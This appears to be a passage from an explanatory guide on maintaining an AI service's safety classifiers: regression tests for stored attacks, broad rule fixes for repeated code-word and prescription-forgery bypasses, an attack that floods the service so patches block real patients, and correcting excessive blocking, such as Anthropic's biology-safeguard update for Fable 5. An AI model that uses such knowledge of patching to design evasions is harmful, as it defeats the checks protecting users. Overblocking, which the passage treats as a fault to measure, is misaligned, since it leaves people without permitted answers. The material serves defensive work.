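As the collection grows, some tests will fail by chance. If each new version has a 1% chance of missing any one stored attack, independently of the others, about 63% of versions will miss at least one attack in a collection of 100. The service's operators therefore need to decide in advance which failures stop a release. A failure on a widely known attack should stop it, while a failure on an obscure variant can wait for the next version.

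#### Replacing repeated patches

A service that has patched several similar attacks has probably been repairing examples of a wider problem. If three patches in a row concern changes to a genuine prescription, the rules probably have a gap, and one new category can replace all three patches. If the patches concern different code words, the service needs a transformation that can use any code word. Delaying the wider repair matters because, in the invented example, each new variant allows 200 misuses before its patch arrives.

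The service can then test whether the old patches are still necessary. It trains one version of the classifier with them and one without, sets both to the same false-positive rate and runs the regression tests. If both versions perform equally well, it can remove the old attacks from training and keep them as tests.

Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer makes repairs could design attacks around the method. For example, someone could flood the service with forgery requests in a style that many patients use, hoping the next patch will block the patients too. Matched harmless examples make this kind of attack harder.

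#### Correcting the repairs

Upkeep also includes undoing excessive blocking. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards on August 7, 2026, about two months after launch. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology questions sent the user to a less capable model after the update. Bypasses tend to get attention quickly because someone reports them, but a user who gets no answer about a lab result may leave without complaining. A developer therefore needs to measure false positives after every repair instead of waiting for complaints.

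After each rule edit, the service has to correct or remove outdated examples in its regression tests as well as its training data. Suppose the rules now allow requests from patients whose prescriptions came from a nurse, but an old test still counts blocking them as correct. The new classifier will rightly allow such a request and fail the test, and someone may then mistakenly retrain it to block them again.
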